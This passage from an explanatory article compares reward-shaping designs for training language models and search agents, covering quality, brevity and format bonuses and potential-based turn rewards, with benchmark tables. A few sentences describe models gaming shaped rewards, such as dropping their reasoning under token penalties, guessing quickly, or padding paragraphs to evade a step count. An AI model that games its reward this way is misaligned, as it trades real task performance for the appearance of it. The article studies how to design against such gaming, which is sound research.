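Zhang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO at α = 0.2, using eight answers per prompt. They compared their bonus with correctness alone and with the same formula using ratings from ReasonFlux-PRM, an existing model that scores reasoning step by step. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five science and general reasoning benchmarks, followed by the average on five mathematics benchmarks:

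| Model | Before training | Correctness only | ReasonFlux bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.4 / 14.6 | 17.3 / 32.5 | 17.5 / 33.3 | 19.4 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.3 / 34.5 | 27.9 / 44.0 | 30.1 / 44.5 | 31.1 / 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.2 / 16.3 | 27.9 / 20.4 | 29.8 / 23.2 | 31.8 / 24.2 |

The new bonus raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points over rewarding correctness alone. It must have done this by helping the models learn, not by changing the goal, since rewarding correctness alone already aims at accuracy.

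One reason may be that the bonus lets a model learn from groups in which every answer is right. Group normalisation cancels the weight α in these groups, so a bonus with α = 0.01 has as much influence as one with α = 0.8. The weight matters only in groups that also contain wrong answers.

The choice of α did matter overall. With α raised to 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the two averages were 30.0% and 45.7%. At 0.8 they were 28.1% and 43.8%, about the same as when rewarding correctness alone. This is consistent with a heavy bonus trading accuracy for quality, although three settings on one model are weak evidence.

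A second theorem in the work gives a lower bound on the improvement from one small update. The bound grows with the spread of the bonuses and with how well they agree with correctness. It can't hold for accuracy, because a model that already answers everything correctly has no room to improve, but the bound is still positive if its answers have different ratings. A bonus helps accuracy in a small update only if choices that lead to better ratings also lead to right answers more often.

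There is good evidence that ratings of reasoning quality can help identify correct answers. Zhang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B write 16 answers to each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. Picking the answer with the best-rated reasoning raised accuracy from 44.7% to 64.0%. The rating model's training data contained no wrong answers.

The bonus also improved reasoning, as intended. Ratings rose steadily throughout training with the bonus, but soon levelled off when only correctness was rewarded. Models trained with the bonus also won most comparisons of reasoning quality, but the judge was again DeepSeek-V3.2, which had labelled the rating model's training data.

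### Rewarding short answers

Brevity is easier to measure than quality, but it can conflict more directly with accuracy. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning and made it answer at once. Of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning, the model still solved just over 90% with three quarters of that reasoning, about 75% with half, and nearly 50% with a quarter.

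Suppose a designer uses Zhang's formula with q as the fraction of the reasoning saved. Taking rounded figures, and ignoring problems that the model solves only when cut short, the rewards on these problems are:

| Reasoning kept | Still right | Reward at α = 0.2 | Reward at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| Three quarters | 90% | 0.77 | **0.56** |
| Half | 75% | 0.68 | **0.56** |
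| A quarter | 50% | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The heavier bonus makes it worthwhile to lose between a tenth and a quarter of the right answers. A trained model can do better than one whose reasoning is simply cut off, because it can learn which parts to leave out.

Han and colleagues' own method, Just-Enough Thinking (JET), trains on both full and shortened reasoning. Among the right answers to a question, the shortest gets the largest length bonus and the longest gets the smallest. Wrong answers get none. The researchers compared it with DAPO, a standard algorithm without this bonus, and with two other methods for shortening answers. Laser-D rewards answers that stay within a target length, and LCR1 prunes unneeded steps. The table gives average accuracy and length in tokens on five mathematics benchmarks:

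| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9%, 4,765 | 74.5%, 4,026 |
| DAPO | 61.1%, 3,822 | 76.0%, 3,405 |
| JET | 63.3%, 2,710 | 75.2%, 2,999 |
| Laser-D | 63.8%, 3,221 | 76.8%, 2,649 |
| LCR1 | 54.4%, 2,682 | 71.8%, 2,238 |

Training with JET shortened both models' answers and made them more accurate. But reinforcement learning usually raises accuracy anyway, so DAPO is a fairer comparison than the untrained models. JET was 2.2 points more accurate than DAPO on the small model and 0.8 points less accurate on the large one. LCR1 produced the shortest answers but lost accuracy on both models. On the large model, Laser-D's answers were shorter and more accurate than JET's.

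Later methods penalise some parts of an answer more than others. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount factor that depends on length, and reports higher accuracy with about 30% fewer tokens. When the penalty was too strong, the model cut its reasoning short instead of solving the problem. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets penalties according to the phase of the reasoning. The share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.08% to 87.67%, so the shorter reasoning didn't reduce useful variety.

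The effect of a length penalty also depends on how length is measured. According to *Beyond Token Length* (2025), penalizing tokens directly can lead a model to drop its reasoning entirely late in training. The paper proposes counting reasoning steps instead, using paragraphs as a stand-in, though a model could get around this by writing longer paragraphs.

### Bonuses for right answers or for all answers

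JET gives its length bonus only to right answers. Suppose a designer instead adds a brevity bonus of up to 0.5 to every answer, on top of 1 for being right. On a hard problem, a model can reason at length, with a 60% chance of being right and a brevity score of 0.1, or guess at once, with a 20% chance and a brevity score of 1:

| Who gets the bonus | Reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = **0.70** |
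| Right answers only | 0.6 × (1 + 0.05) = **0.63** | 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.30 |

A bonus for short responses favors guessing if it is given regardless of correctness. Restricting the bonus to correct responses means that a short guess earns it only when the guess is right.

The worst cases differ in the same way. In this table, p is the best possible accuracy, w is the largest added bonus, and the last column is the lowest accuracy that a policy can have and still be optimal after shaping:

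| Design | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by quality | 1 − α to 1 | 0 | (1 − α)p |
| Added to right answers | 1 to 1 + w | 0 | p/(1 + w) |
| Added to all answers | 1 to 1 + w | 0 to w | p − w, or 0 if that is negative |

The first two designs differ only in scale when w = α/(1 − α). With w = 0.5 and a best possible accuracy of 20%, a bonus for right answers guarantees at least 13% accuracy, while a bonus for all answers guarantees no minimum accuracy. If w is above 1, a bonus for all answers can make a short wrong answer earn more than a long right one, so it doesn't preserve the optimal policy even for a model that could always be right.

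Han and colleagues tested this choice on their 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Length bonus | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Right answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Giving the bonus to all answers was worse on both counts. According to the arithmetic, the model should have drifted towards quick guesses, but its answers stayed nearly as long as before training. Han and colleagues think the pressure to shorten right answers weakened because short wrong answers and long right ones earned about the same reward. Results were also erratic at their other settings, where raising the weight of the length bonus by half made answers longer when only right answers received it. A calculation of the optimum doesn't reliably predict where a short training run will end.

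*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also applies its shaping only to correct answers, but for a different reason. It gives extra weight to the most important tokens, and in an incorrect answer those are the tokens the model should re-examine.

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a stricter safeguard in the Short-RL method, which can turn off the length penalty when accuracy in a batch of answers drops. This protects correctness more directly than any fixed penalty weight, though accuracy in a single batch is a noisy signal. The survey also describes Autothink, which rewards right answers for being short and wrong answers for being long, to encourage thorough attempts when the model fails.

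Format bonuses usually go to right and wrong answers alike. In JET, any answer that puts its result in a box gets one. Once a model always does this, the bonus is the same for every answer and has no effect on which is best. Before then, it can do harm if long reasoning sometimes hits the token limit before the model gives a boxed result. Suppose a model that reasons at length finishes 60% of the time and is then always right, while a quick guess always finishes and is right 45% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a format bonus of 0.5, reasoning earns 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 on average and guessing earns 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. Giving the bonus only to right answers would make reasoning earn more than guessing.

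Jia and colleagues compared three quality bonuses while training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. Two give every answer up to 1 extra point, based either on a reward model's verdict on each step or on a judge's overall score. The third ranks the right answers in a group and gives each between −0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0. Wrong answers get no bonus. The researchers also counted how many right answers came with reasoning that supported them:

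| Training reward | Accuracy | Right, with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Correctness only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| With step verdicts, all answers | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| With judge's score, all answers | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| With ranking, right answers only | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Training on correctness alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the gain came from answers whose reasoning didn't support them. Ranking did best on both measures. The judge's score didn't lower accuracy even though wrong answers could receive it, so the reliability of the rating seems to matter as well as which answers can receive it.

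The ranking bonus can favour less accurate answers because it rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. This can happen even though the bonuses in a group sum to 0, which makes a policy's average reward exactly its accuracy. Suppose nearly all the answers in a large group are of a kind that is right 90% of the time, and one is of a kind that has better reasoning but is right only 70% of the time. When that one is right, it outranks the rest and earns 1.5, for an average of 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. The others average about 0.9. Training therefore shifts towards the less accurate kind, and the average reward falls to 0.7 once every answer is of that kind. A third kind, with still better reasoning and 50% accuracy, could then displace it. A smaller weight on the ranking would make each of these shifts harder. Accuracy rose in Jia and colleagues' experiment, so this problem didn't occur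 there.

### Agents that use tools over many turns

A language model that searches the web or runs programs acts in a stochastic environment, because the results it gets back vary. Often no policy can guarantee a right answer, so even a model of unlimited ability may have to choose between 90% accuracy and better-rated answers. For example, checking a second source can make an answer more reliable but less efficient. *LOTAPO* (2026) notes that training for search agents may add format rewards, limits on tool use and penalties for searching to the reward for a right answer.

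Potential-based bonuses avoid the problem if they cancel. In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) reward each turn of a search agent by how much it helps a "teacher", an earlier copy of the model, predict the right answer. The potential Φ is the logarithm of the probability the teacher assigns to the accepted answers, and each turn earns a multiple of the change in Φ. They claim that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged when there is no discounting and the potential is 0 at the end.

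Under those conditions the claim is correct. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 at the start. A good search raises it to 0.5 and a bad one lowers it to 0.05:

| Search | Bonus for the search | Bonus for the final turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.61 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Bad | −0.69 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

The total is 2.30 whatever the search engine returns, so randomness in the results causes no problem. But the reward for the final turn has to include more than the ordinary change in Φ, or the agent would keep a bonus for leaving the teacher confident.

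The final turn's bonus is larger after a bad search and doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) studied a similar effect in small grid worlds. Its potentials were also negative, so stepping into lava, which ends the episode, earned a bonus. With a potential based on straight-line distance, agents died in lava more than twice as often early in training, although dying was never optimal. The paper also notes that the guarantee covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, because the bonuses add up to the same total on every trajectory. For the same reason, a search agent's potential can use the right answer even though the agent can't see it.

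Xie and colleagues measured how often the agent's answer exactly matched an accepted one, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Training reward, all with PPO | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.28% | 30.15% |
| With rule-based turn rewards | 29.49% | 28.19% |
| With TIPS | 41.71% | 33.60% |

The rule-based rewards went to correct tool calls and, for the smaller model, also to searches that returned the answer. They don't cancel, and they lowered accuracy on both models.

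It is less clear why TIPS helped. The researchers set PPO to credit each turn with the whole undiscounted return that follows, and with that setting, bonuses that cancel don't favour one action over another. The gain must therefore have come from how the value network learns, or from bonuses that didn't fully cancel in practice.

The final potential doesn't need to be 0 if the potential is the task's own score. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a searcher that collects evidence and a generator that answers from it. After each search, the generator answers again, and the searcher earns the change in the score. If the score goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the two searches earn 0.3 and 0.4. The total is the final score minus the starting score. If the generator is fixed, the searcher can't affect the starting score, so this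 reward preserves its optimal policies.

Other recent work states the conditions correctly but tests them less. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves invariance for agents built around a fixed language model when the final potential is 0, but sets all potentials to 0 in its experiments. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the conditions for potentials that depend on the conversation history. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that rewards written freely by a language model are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, and recommends using the model's ratings as potentials instead.

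Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, borrow the idea of potentials to credit useful steps in failed episodes, without claiming invariance. In a simulated household, an agent may correctly open the cabinet where a mug belongs but later fail the task. GRPO would penalise every step equally. Their method estimates a potential for each observation from the average outcome of all sampled episodes that passed through it, so opening the cabinet earns credit if other episodes succeeded from there.

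The changes in potential would add up to the final reward minus the starting potential, much like the searcher's rewards. But the method rescales the changes separately for each observation, so a trivial difference in one room can count as much as a decisive one in another. It also gives the changes more weight on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds. The sums no longer match the original reward, and Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a training signal rather than a reward transformation that preserves the optimal policy.

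*IG-Search* (2026) likewise rewards each search query for the information it adds, even when every sampled answer is wrong. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached an average exact-match score of 43.0%, 1.6 points above the best method that scored only whole trajectories. Because failed episodes can also receive this reward, a designer has to keep it small relative to the reward for a right answer.
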